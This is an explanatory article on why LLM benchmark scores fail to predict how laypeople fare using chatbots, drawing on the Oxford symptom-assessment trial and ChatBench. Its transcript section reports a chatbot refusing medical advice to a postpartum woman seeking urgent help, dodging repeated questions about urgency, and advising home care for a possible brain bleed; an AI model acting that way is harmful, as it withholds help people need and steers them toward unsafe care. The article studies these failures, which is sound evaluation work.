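# Why benchmark accuracy fails to predict outcomes when laypeople use AI

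## What does a benchmark score measure, and what does it leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now do very well on benchmarks of medical, legal and general knowledge, and developers often publish the scores when they release a new model. These scores don't reliably predict how often people who consult the model will reach the right answer. Several experiments, including a University of Oxford trial in which members of the public used chatbots to assess symptoms, have found that people without expertise often do much worse with a model than the model does by itself, and sometimes no better than people using a search engine. In other experiments, people clearly did better with a model's help.

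Many people already put such questions to chatbots. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from June in which 34% of 3,488 adults reported using chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

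There are fewer figures for law. The largest survey is *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), for which the British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab questioned 3,287 people across the UK. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot. Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) reports that younger people do this more, with a share of 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

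In the Pew survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and only 5% rated it lower. These ratings don't show whether the information was correct, because someone who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to give it a low rating.

### Three benchmarks and a sample question from each

MedQA is a standard test of medical knowledge. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built it from medical licensing exams and mock tests. Its English part has 12,723 questions from the United States, each with four options and one right answer. One question describes a 27-year-old man who arrives at urgent care after three days of pain on urination. He uses condoms with his girlfriend, but had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip to Cancún. He also has type 1 diabetes.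 The question includes his temperature, blood pressure and pulse, the findings of a physical examination, a urine test that shows signs of white blood cells, and a negative urine culture. The test-taker must choose the most likely cause from the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* (the right answer), lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The best system Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right, where guessing would give 25%. Leading models now get the great majority right.

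Most of a clinician's work was already done in that exam question. It gives the patient's travel and sexual history and the relevant urine test results, and it narrows the possible causes to four. A man at home with the same pain has no test results. He may not connect the pain with his trip, or may not want to mention the trip, and he may type only that it burns when he urinates and ask whether he should worry. Researchers call a message that leaves out facts needed for a correct answer an underspecified prompt. He also wants to know whether to see a clinician today, which the exam question doesn't cover.

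The standard test of general knowledge is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One high-school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75 but leaves out one end of the list.

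The original scoring procedure has little in common with a conversation. The tester gives the model a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a subject, then up to five example questions with their answers, then the new question followed by the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counts as its choice. It gives no explanation for anyone to read. Accuracy is the share of choices that match the answer key. For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues reported 34.5% accuracy for non-specialists they recruited online and an estimated 89.8% for experts.

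*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks drawn from 36 sources, and legal professionals made many of the tasks by hand. In one task, the model must decide which body of American law governs a contract. The prompt first states the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) covers sales of movable goods, while the common law, made by judges, covers real estate and services. It then describes a case in which Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. The correct answer is the UCC, because a bike is a movable good. If the frame cracked a day later, Bob would want to know whether he could get his $50 back. He has probably never heard of the UCC, so he would be unlikely to include the relevant rule when asking a chatbot.

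Another LegalBench task is much closer to public use, and I think it is the most telling of these examples because a layperson wrote the text.

In one of the benchmark's 162 tasks, the model reads a post on a public legal forum from someone living on social services who asks why officials have demanded twelve months of bank information. The model only has to decide whether the post is about public benefits. Answering "yes" earns full marks but doesn't tell the writer why officials want the records. Of the 162 tasks, 112 require a choice between two answers, and only seven call for open-ended writing. Guha and colleagues also included only questions with objectively correct answers, and they state that the benchmark is no help where reasonable people may disagree.

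These choices suit the benchmarks' purpose. Every model gets the same questions, so differences in score reflect the models rather than the people asking, and a computer can do most of the marking. Guha and colleagues wanted to help lawyers judge which tools to use, and lawyers can supply the rule and pick out the facts themselves. A low score is useful to laypeople too, because a model that fails on complete, clear questions is unlikely to do better on vague ones. But a high score doesn't reliably predict what will happen when a layperson like Bob uses the model.

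### Three accuracies and two differences

Comparing people with models takes three measurements. Benchmark scores measure model-alone accuracy, which is how often a model is right when the tester gives it the full question directly. User-alone accuracy is how often a person is right without the model, either unaided or with usual resources such as a search engine. User-with-AI accuracy is how often a person's final answer is right after they consult the model.

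Two subtractions follow:

interaction gap = model-alone accuracy − user-with-AI accuracy

uplift = user-with-AI accuracy − user-alone accuracy

The interaction gap is how much worse a person using the model scores than the model alone. Uplift is how much better a person scores with the model than without it. Together, they equal the difference between the model's score alone and the person's score alone. A system can have both a large gap and a positive uplift when the person using it scores between the person alone and the model alone. The table shows invented figures for three chatbots.

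| Invented figures | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-alone accuracy | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| User-with-AI accuracy | 60% | 35% | 65% |
| User-alone accuracy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Interaction gap (points) | 35 | 60 | 15 |
| Uplift (points) | +20 | −5 | +25 |

Chatbots A and B have the same benchmark score, but A helps its users and B harms them. Chatbot C has the lowest score and helps its users most. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found chatbot A's pattern in practice when people used GPT-4o on mathematics questions. They did better than people working alone but worse than the model alone. People using a model can also do better than the model alone if they catch enough of its mistakes.

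Uplift depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people reach 35% with a chatbot, 25% unaided and 40% with a search engine. The uplift is ten points against the unaided group and minus five against the search engine group. Which comparison is fair depends on what people would otherwise do. People often can't get help from a doctor or a lawyer, and their realistic alternative is then a search engine or nothing. KFF reported that 19% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider. Many of the disputes in the JUSTICE survey concerned housing, employment, debt and other matters that British legal aid largely doesn't cover.

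### From a problem to an outcome

Four steps connect a person's problem to its outcome: the person describes the problem, the model replies, the person interprets the reply and decides what to believe or do, and the person acts. A benchmark tests only the model's reply to a description written by an expert. User-with-AI accuracy covers the first three steps.

Even studies with human participants usually don't observe what people actually do. Experimenters often give participants a vignette, a short written case to treat as real, because they need to know the right answer to mark the responses. Someone who correctly decides that a vignette calls for an ambulance might still wait until morning if they had the same pain at night.

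A little probability shows where a right answer can get lost before that point. Either the right answer appears somewhere in the conversation or it doesn't, and in each case the person may or may not finish with it:

P(final answer right) = P(right answer shown) × P(adopted if shown) + P(not shown) × P(right anyway)

"Shown" means only that the model's output included the right answer, perhaps as one of several suggestions. "Right anyway" covers people who already knew the answer, worked it out or guessed correctly.

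Take a model that scores 95% alone, and invent the rest. Because people describe their problems incompletely, the right answer turns up in only 65% of conversations. When it does, people adopt it 45% of the time. When it doesn't, 10% of them are right anyway. Then

0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.2925 + 0.035 ≈ 0.33

If a model is right 95% of the time and its users are right 33% of the time, the interaction gap is 62 points. This gap does not measure whether the users are better off with the model, which depends on how often similar people are right without it. If those people are right 20% of the time unaided, the uplift is 13 points, but if they are right 40% of the time with a search engine, the uplift is −7 points.

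The calculation does not use the chatbot's 95% accuracy when working alone. A better benchmark score can help users only by changing one of the quantities the calculation does use, and the effect may be small. If the chatbot drew out missing facts well enough to show the right answer in 95% of conversations, but adoption stayed at 45%, final accuracy would rise only to about 43%. If the right answer still appeared in 65% of conversations but people adopted it every time, final accuracy would be about 69%. With these numbers, raising adoption by ten percentage points adds 6.5 points to final accuracy, while raising the share of conversations that show the right answer by ten points adds 3.5. Other numbers could reverse the order, so an experiment needs to record the conversations as well as the final answers.

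"Adopted if shown" includes people who would have given the right answer without help, so 45% overstates how often the model changed someone's answer for the better. "Right anyway" can fall below user-alone accuracy because the cases the model misses may be harder, or because its wrong suggestions may have drawn people away from a correct first guess. Transcripts alone can't separate these explanations, so a study also needs a comparison group that works on the same cases without the model.

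## What happened when members of the public used chatbots to assess symptoms?

The University of Oxford ran a user trial, which randomly assigns real people to an AI system or to a comparison. The trial measured all three accuracies on the same medical cases, so its results give both an interaction gap and an uplift. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave most of their 1,298 participants a chatbot and told the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbot users were worse than the others at naming what might be wrong and no better at deciding where to go for help.

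### Ten cases and two questions

Each participant read a vignette that addressed them as the patient. In one, they are a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* also reports that it hurts the student to look down, and that he drinks regularly, lives with six friends and has just finished stressful exams. The last three details are distractions. The student has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. All ten vignettes contained more detail than the case required, so participants had to work out which facts to pass on. The other nine covered a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia, gallstones, pain from a kidney stone, ulcerative colitis, anaemia, tinnitus, allergic rhinitis (such as hay fever) and the common cold.

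Participants then answered two questions, which they could see throughout. They chose which healthcare service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Researchers call this chosen level of care a disposition. Participants were also asked to name every medical condition they considered relevant to their choice.

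Three doctors revised each vignette until they all agreed on the best disposition and thought the choice would be clear to any trained professional. A participant's disposition had to match theirs exactly to be scored as correct. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain each case, along with serious "red flag" conditions to consider. Bean and colleagues merged the four lists, and a participant who named at least one condition on the merged list was scored as correct. A computer matched the names, allowing for misspellings.

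The trial ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024 and used three models that were current at the time. The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o because it was widely used, and Meta's Llama 3 because developers can download it and build medical chatbots on it. The third model, Cohere's Command R+, searches the internet before it answers. Participants didn't know which model they had. They had to send it at least one message per vignette and could continue for as long as they liked. In the control group, most people used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website.

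Each participant could complete up to two vignettes, and the researchers kept recruiting until every group had produced 600 responses. To measure how accurate each model was on its own, they gave it the full text of each vignette and the same two questions 60 times.

### The results

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
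| Participant names a relevant condition | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | 47.0% |
| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant picks the right disposition | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | about 43% |

On their own, the three models averaged 94.9% accuracy for conditions and 56.3% for dispositions. Participants using the models scored at least 60 points lower for conditions and about 12 points lower for dispositions. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the control group scored 47% for conditions, about 12 points higher than even the best chatbot group. For dispositions, the chatbot groups scored about the same as the control group, with no significant differences.

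Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). VentureBeat made the common mistake of reporting this as "76% more likely". Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the chance itself. In the control group, 47% named a relevant condition, compared with about 34% of chatbot users, which makes the control group roughly 40% more likely to do so. That is still a large difference, and the control group was also more likely to name a red-flag condition.

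More than half of the participants in every group chose the wrong disposition, although guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. Their mistakes tended towards under-triage, which means choosing or advising less urgent care than the case needs. Over-triage is the opposite. Developers have a reason to make chatbots over-cautious, which could lead to many unnecessary visits to health services. Bean and colleagues looked for this effect and found only a small tendency towards more urgent choices among users of GPT-4o and Llama 3, which wasn't statistically significant.

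The gap for dispositions is much smaller, mainly because the models were weak at this task themselves. Even when given a doctor's full description, they chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time, and Llama 3's users did not do significantly worse than Llama 3 alone. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, offers an explanation in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. She thinks models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and get little practice in the looser judgements that doctors learn from experience. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". That fits the results for conditions well, but it fits those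 for dispositions less well because the models often lacked the right answer too.

Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the trial's medical work, warned in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. The transcripts contain dangerous advice, as the next part shows. But people using a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people using a search engine, so the trial doesn't show that switching from a search engine to a chatbot makes people's decisions less safe.

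Participants' opinions of chatbots were a poor guide to how much chatbots had helped. Bean and colleagues report that, after the trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had done worse than the control group at working out what was wrong. Participants' confidence in individual answers was more informative, because people across the trial tended to be more confident about the dispositions they had got right.

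### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues kept the conversations, so they could check whether the models had mentioned a relevant condition. GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The same models named one in more than 90% of cases when given the full vignette. About a quarter of the right answers therefore never reached participants. Missing facts explain part of that loss. Another part may come from what people asked, since someone who only asks what to do can get an answer that names no condition.

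More was lost at the next step. At most 34.5% of participants in any chatbot group named a relevant condition in their final answer, and at least 65.7% had seen one. Suppose that every right answer came from a conversation in which the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Then the share of people who adopted it was at most

34.5 ÷ 65.7 ≈ 53%

The true share must be lower if some people were right without the chatbot's help. This upper limit also allows a rough estimate of what better symptom descriptions could achieve. If the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations and people had still adopted it 53% of the time, about half of the final answers would have been right, only slightly more than the control group's 47%. In practice the two steps probably affect each other, because a chatbot with all the facts might also give a shorter and clearer list.

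Participants had no good way to tell which of the chatbots' suggestions to take seriously. The chatbots gave an average of 2.21 different conditions per conversation, but only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions each, of which 38.7% were on the list. This was only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked and sometimes unprompted, and the other nine never did. The researchers were counting incomplete first messages, which become mistakes only if the chatbot fails to ask for the missing information.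 The Star, however, reports the finding as user error causing about half of the mistakes.

One participant with the gallstones vignette wrote that they got severe stomach pains for up to an hour, sometimes with vomiting, and that the pains seemed to follow takeaway meals. They didn't say where in the abdomen it hurt or how often, details that could have pointed to gallstones. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and according to VentureBeat the participant gave indigestion as their answer.

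Two participants assigned the case of the student with a brain bleed received conflicting advice from GPT-4o, according to transcripts printed in The Star. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o replied that this might be a migraine or a tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and ordinary painkillers. The other wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", had a stiff neck and trouble concentrating, and couldn't stand the light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room or call emergency services, because it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

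These messages are similar, but only the second participant said the headache came on suddenly. A sudden, severe headache is the classic sign of this type of bleed, so a doctor might also have found the second message more alarming. The first reply was still bad, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, which GPT-4o raised in the other conversation. The first participant had given enough information to justify urgent care, or at least a question about how the headache began, but GPT-4o asked no questions.

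Other transcripts contain chatbot mistakes that participants could not have prevented by writing better messages. In two conversations, the chatbot first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In another conversation, the chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and advice to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

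Participants used the chatbot in very different ways. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could tell them. One person deliberately held back a fact and used it later to check the chatbot's suggestions. Another explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some people successfully corrected the chatbot. In a conversation about kidney stone pain described by Bean and colleagues, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

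*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) later examined how well the chatbots ran the conversations. It used twelve of the longest conversations from two of the vignettes, half from participants who had picked the right disposition and half from those who hadn't. Two experts rated them with a method that medical schools use to assess applicants' behaviour towards patients. The chatbots were polite, but they rarely asked targeted questions and were poor at "structuring", which in this method includes getting the essential facts and putting them in order.

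In one of these conversations, the chatbot first describes a person's abdominal pain and vomiting as likely to be short-lived. When the person explains that the problem has gone on for months, the chatbot calls it a cause for concern. The person then asks twice whether they need to be seen today, and both times the chatbot replies that it can't find any information about that. In another conversation, a woman who has recently given birth asks for urgent medical help, and the chatbot refuses to give medical advice. When she describes exhaustion and breathlessness, it brings up angina and heart attacks, but later it lists milder possibilities. When she asks whether her situation is urgent, the chatbot only advises her in general terms to seek care if she is worried.

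Conversations may run long because they go badly, so these twelve probably make the chatbots look worse than a random sample would. They do show that persistence wasn't always enough to get a clear answer. Both of these people asked directly about urgency, which participants had to decide in the trial, and neither got one.

### The comparison with exam questions

Bean and colleagues also tested whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They searched MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, for items that mentioned the conditions in their vignettes. This gave them 236 questions, from 6 for tinnitus to 40 each for pneumonia and anaemia. They scored the three models on each condition's questions in the standard way.

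In all 30 comparisons (three models on ten vignettes), the model's exam score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In 26, it was also higher than the share who chose the right disposition. In several cases, the model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right.

Users scored lower than the models did in the exam, and the two sets of scores mostly didn't rise and fall together, so a developer couldn't simply adjust for the difference. When a model did well on a vignette in the exam, its users didn't reliably do well on the same vignette. Simulated users, which were language models instructed to play the patient, didn't predict the human results well either.

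The evidence for this lack of correlation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. There were only six questions on tinnitus, so each one moves the score by 17 points, and only ten on brain bleeds, so each one moves it by 10. Noise of that size can hide a moderate relationship. The trial also had only three models, too few to show whether people generally do better with a model that has a higher overall score. Still, someone who had seen only the exam results would have expected these chatbots to help, but they made people worse at naming conditions.

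### Objections to the trial

Much of the criticism has concerned the age of the models. GPT-4o was already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. According to The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased it out, and that its newer models were much better at health questions and asked follow-up questions about six times as often. The follow-up questions are the most relevant change, because the models in the trial already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the facts. A model could therefore improve much more by asking for missing facts than by having more medical knowledge.

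Bean and colleagues accept that their results are only a lower bound on what newer models might do, but doubt that better benchmark scores will automatically mean better results for users. Newer models may also give advice before getting answers to follow-up questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent vague opening messages to three newer models in July 2026. In 9 of 12 runs, the model gave home care advice before the patient had answered anything. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to zero. This small demonstration used four invented cases and no human users, so it can't show how people would have fared.

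The comparison group is also out of date. Bean and colleagues note that AI summaries in search results were still in limited use in late 2024, so using a search engine mostly meant reading web pages. A control group today would see a lot of AI-written text. For both reasons, the trial's exact percentages describe 2024, and only new user trials can update them. One such trial comparing chatbots with internet search is already complete, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*.

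The effect of using vignettes is harder to judge. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, pointed out in The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone who is ill can answer questions that the vignette doesn't cover, such as whether pressing on the spot makes it hurt more. They would also have more reason to keep going until they got a clear answer. But the doctors who wrote the vignettes had already identified the important symptoms and put them into words, which a sick person has to do alone. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that a person in blinding pain wouldn't write a very good prompt.

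Bean and colleagues used vignettes so that every group faced the same cases and nobody came to harm. They suggest moving to more realistic conditions once chatbots succeed on written cases, which seems the right order. The study is also limited because its vignettes described common conditions, many of which people can recognise from everyday life or find with a quick search. The researchers acknowledge that rarer illnesses might give different results. A search engine may be much less useful for those, so a chatbot could help people more than a search engine does, even if they still did far worse than the model alone.

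The participants also may not have tried hard enough. They were recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and each received £2.25. Bean and colleagues mention no bonus for right answers, so participants had little financial reason to send a second or third message. This could have widened the interaction gap, since a model answering alone doesn't depend on participants' effort. Low effort doesn't easily explain the negative uplift, because the control group got the same pay and did better. Being required to use a chatbot might have led people to accept its first reply and move on, but people at home do that too.

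The groups were reasonably comparable. The researchers matched each one to the make-up of the UK population, and similar numbers dropped out of each after the trial itself had started (101 people in total). They also replaced 98 participants whose chatbot had failed to respond because of a technical fault. A few people in the control group used a chatbot anyway and some chatbot users relied on search, which would tend to understate the differences between the groups. Prolific, which helped to fund the study, has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation that developers test their systems on human users. The researchers state that the funders had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

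A more serious problem is that the study scored participants on naming conditions, which people don't need to do to act sensibly. A participant who decided that a terrible headache called for an ambulance, without knowing why, would have scored zero on that question. The scoring may also have favoured the control group, because looking up symptoms on the NHS website leads to a page with the name of a condition at the top. The disposition question was less prone to these problems because it required no medical vocabulary. Neither group did better on it.

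The same scoring rule probably inflates the models' scores. One match was enough and wrong suggestions weren't penalized, so a long list had a better chance than a short one. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, but a model that has to name all relevant conditions can easily produce many more, so some of the 60-point gap may reflect the length of its list. List length doesn't affect the 12-point gap for dispositions, because people and models could choose only one of the five options. That makes it the safer figure to quote for how much worse people did than the models they were using.

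Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that it was "somewhat misleading" to say the models did much better alone, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. The researchers used no special prompts. They gave the models the vignettes and the same questions the participants were asked, though one at a time. But Schmid is right about the vignettes, which doctors wrote and which contained all the important facts. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, similarly says in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that models do well with the kind of organised summary clinicians learn to write, but may not help when the information is incomplete or disorganised.

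The 94.9% figure measures what the models could do after a doctor had described the case. Participants had the same description on their screens, but about half of those in the sampled transcripts initially left out something important. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem because both groups were ordinary people who had read the same text, and only one group had a chatbot.

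## Does the gap also appear on general test questions?

The gap in the Oxford trial depended partly on doctors writing up the symptoms and on how many conditions an answer could list. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because people and models get the same text and can pick only one option. For ChatBench, Chang and colleagues used 396 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Each participant read a question, asked a chatbot about it in their own words, and then chose an answer. People using the stronger of two models usually scored lower than that model alone, but much higher than people with no help.

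### How ChatBench worked

The set has 84 questions on physics, 84 on morals and 228 on mathematics from elementary school to college level. Each moral question describes two short scenarios and asks in which the narrator does something clearly wrong. Some MMLU questions contain errors, so Chang and colleagues kept only questions that had passed both another team's manual review and their own check.

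ChatBench recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific and paid them $5 each, plus 10 cents for every right answer. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and promise not to use a search engine or any other tool. ChatBench's user-alone accuracy is therefore the accuracy of people working without help, whereas the Oxford control group could look things up. Including two pilot studies, the dataset has 7,336 conversations.

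Participants were randomly assigned to one of two conditions. In the answer-first condition, they tried each of the nine questions themselves before opening the chat, which shows how each person's answer changed after using the chatbot. But someone who has already committed to an answer may use a chatbot differently, so the other participants went straight to the AI, as most people would at home. Accuracy with the chatbot was similar in both conditions, never differing by more than six points.

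Chang and colleagues also scored the models alone in two ways. For the letter-only score, they had the model reply with just a letter, much as in MMLU's original scoring. For the free-text score, they pasted in the question and its four options with no instructions, which allowed the model to work through a calculation before answering. GPT-4o then picked out the final answer. The researchers collected 50 answers per question from each model with each method because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts.

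### Results

The table shows the results for people who went straight to the AI. The interaction gap is calculated from the free-text score.

| | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | User with AI | User alone | Interaction gap (points) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 74% | 99% | 92% | 78% | 7 | +14 |
| High school mathematics | 49% | 85% | 70% | 41% | 15 | +29 |
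| College mathematics | 44% | 73% | 52% | 28% | 21 | +24 |
| Physics | 96% | 97% | 84% | 55% | 13 | +29 |
| Morals | 80% | 72% | 79% | 73% | −7 | +6 |
| **Llama-3.1-8b** | | | | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 43% | 88% | 86% | 81% | 2 | +5 |
| High school mathematics | 30% | 64% | 62% | 45% | 2 | +17 |
| College mathematics | 30% | 41% | 46% | 40% | −5 | +6 |
| Physics | 57% | 62% | 67% | 46% | −5 | +21 |
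| Morals | 31% | 49% | 72% | 79% | −23 | −7 |

With GPT-4o, both the gap and the uplift were statistically significant in mathematics and physics. Its users did much better than they would have alone, but they scored between 7 and 21 points lower than the model did by itself. With Llama, the only significant gap was the negative one on moral questions, and the only significant uplifts were in high school mathematics and physics.

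Letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of users with AI by an average of 21 percentage points, and were usually lower. Free-text scores differed by an average of 10 points. On high school mathematics, GPT-4o's letter-only score was 21 points below its users' accuracy, while its free-text score was 15 points above it. Users therefore look more accurate than the model if it is scored on letters alone, but they were less accurate than its free-text answers. A published interaction gap is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how they let the model answer.

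When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. Among their users, the gap was 9 points for people who went straight to the AI and 5 points for those who answered on their own first. Averaged over the five sets of questions, GPT-4o's users scored about 10 points below GPT-4o, while Llama's users scored 6 to 9 points above Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that a developer might reasonably prefer a small model that runs on the user's own device if users lose so little accuracy. But some of the accuracy of Llama's users came from what they already knew. GPT-4o raised its users' accuracy by about 20 points on average, compared with 8 to 12 for Llama, so it was still clearly more helpful.

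Chang and colleagues also checked whether people succeed on the same questions as the model, which averages can't show. For each question, they compared the model's free-text accuracy with the accuracy of the people who had asked it about that question. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.45 for people who went straight to the AI and 0.46 for those who answered first. Because only a few people answered each question, chance alone would keep it below 1. To find out how far below, the researchers simulated users exactly as accurate as the model on every question, with as many answers per question as in the real study. The simulated correlation was between 0.88 and 0.94.

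Benchmark scores and user-with-AI accuracy are therefore different quantities. The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.45, because each question had only about four answers per model and condition, and chance distorts middling scores more than scores near 0% or 100%. The model's accuracy predicted uplift even less well, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27. Chang and colleagues also predicted user-with-AI accuracy by combining the model's accuracy on a question with that of unaided people. These predictions reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.63, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

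### What happened in the conversations

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. It labelled only 34% as resembling the benchmark, meaning that the participant's first real message closely repeated the question, the model gave an answer, and the participant submitted it.

Chatting with the AI corrected far more answers than it made wrong. In the answer-first condition, 54% of wrong first answers became right after the chat, while 10% of right ones became wrong. If 60 out of 100 first answers are right, people lose 6 of them and gain about 22, for a total of 76. At these rates, only people who already get more than 84% right would score lower after the chat, and they would probably be better than most at noticing a bad suggestion. Few of the corrections seem to have come from just having a second attempt. In the second pilot, 63 of the 66 answers that participants changed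 from wrong to right matched the chatbot's.

Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a participant got a question wrong even though the model, working alone, had answered it correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of more than 300 such conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Llama gave the right answer in 23% of 116 such conversations, no clear answer in 34%, and a wrong answer in 43%. In most of these failures, then, the model never gave the participant the right answer. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, many participants had seen a relevant condition but didn't name it.

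In 69% of these GPT-4o conversations, the participant's first real message was not a close copy of the question. People often asked something related but different, and left out information needed to solve a mathematics problem, even though the whole question was on their screen.

Some of this loss may come from the experiment itself, because Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting. They wanted to imitate people who have a question but no text to copy, and they regard the free-text score as a good estimate of what pasting would achieve. The restriction is reasonable for someone describing a pain or a quarrel with a landlord, but less so for a student with a worksheet, who can paste or photograph the problem and would probably get close to the model's own accuracy.

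Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation. Chang and colleagues ran one pilot with the 10-cent bonus and one without, and the bonus raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Both the pilots and the bonus were small, but the result gives some reason to doubt that paying the Oxford participants for right answers would have helped them do much better.

Chang and colleagues also examined cases where a participant using a model correctly answered a question that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. The model gave the right answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama, possibly because of how the participant asked. In about 10%, the model's answer changed from wrong or unclear to right during the conversation. In other cases the model never gave the right answer but the participant chose it anyway, which happened more often with Llama. Some of these correct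 choices were lucky guesses, since a person who rules out one wrong option out of four and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time.

On the moral questions, people using Llama scored 23 points higher than Llama did alone. But people already knew most of the answers, scoring 79% without it, and the chatbot gave them no measurable help.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) later reanalyzed 2,199 conversations from the answer-first condition, all of them ones in which the chatbot gave one of the four letters as its definite answer. Users' accuracy rose from 61% before the chat to 82% after it. GPT-4o's users reached 85%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone. This 3-point gap is much smaller than the 10-point average in the full study, possibly because the reanalysis leaves out conversations in which the model never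 gave a clear answer. The questions that chatbots answer definitely may also be easier.

Kong and colleagues estimated that people gave a chatbot's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. In their model, a person converts each piece of evidence into log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being right) and chooses the option with the stronger evidence. Suppose someone is 70% sure of option A, and a chatbot that is right 90% of the time recommends B. The log-odds are 0.85 for A and 2.20 for B, so the person should choose B. But underweighting the chatbot's evidence reduces 2.20 to 0.63, which is less than 0.85, so the person stays with A.

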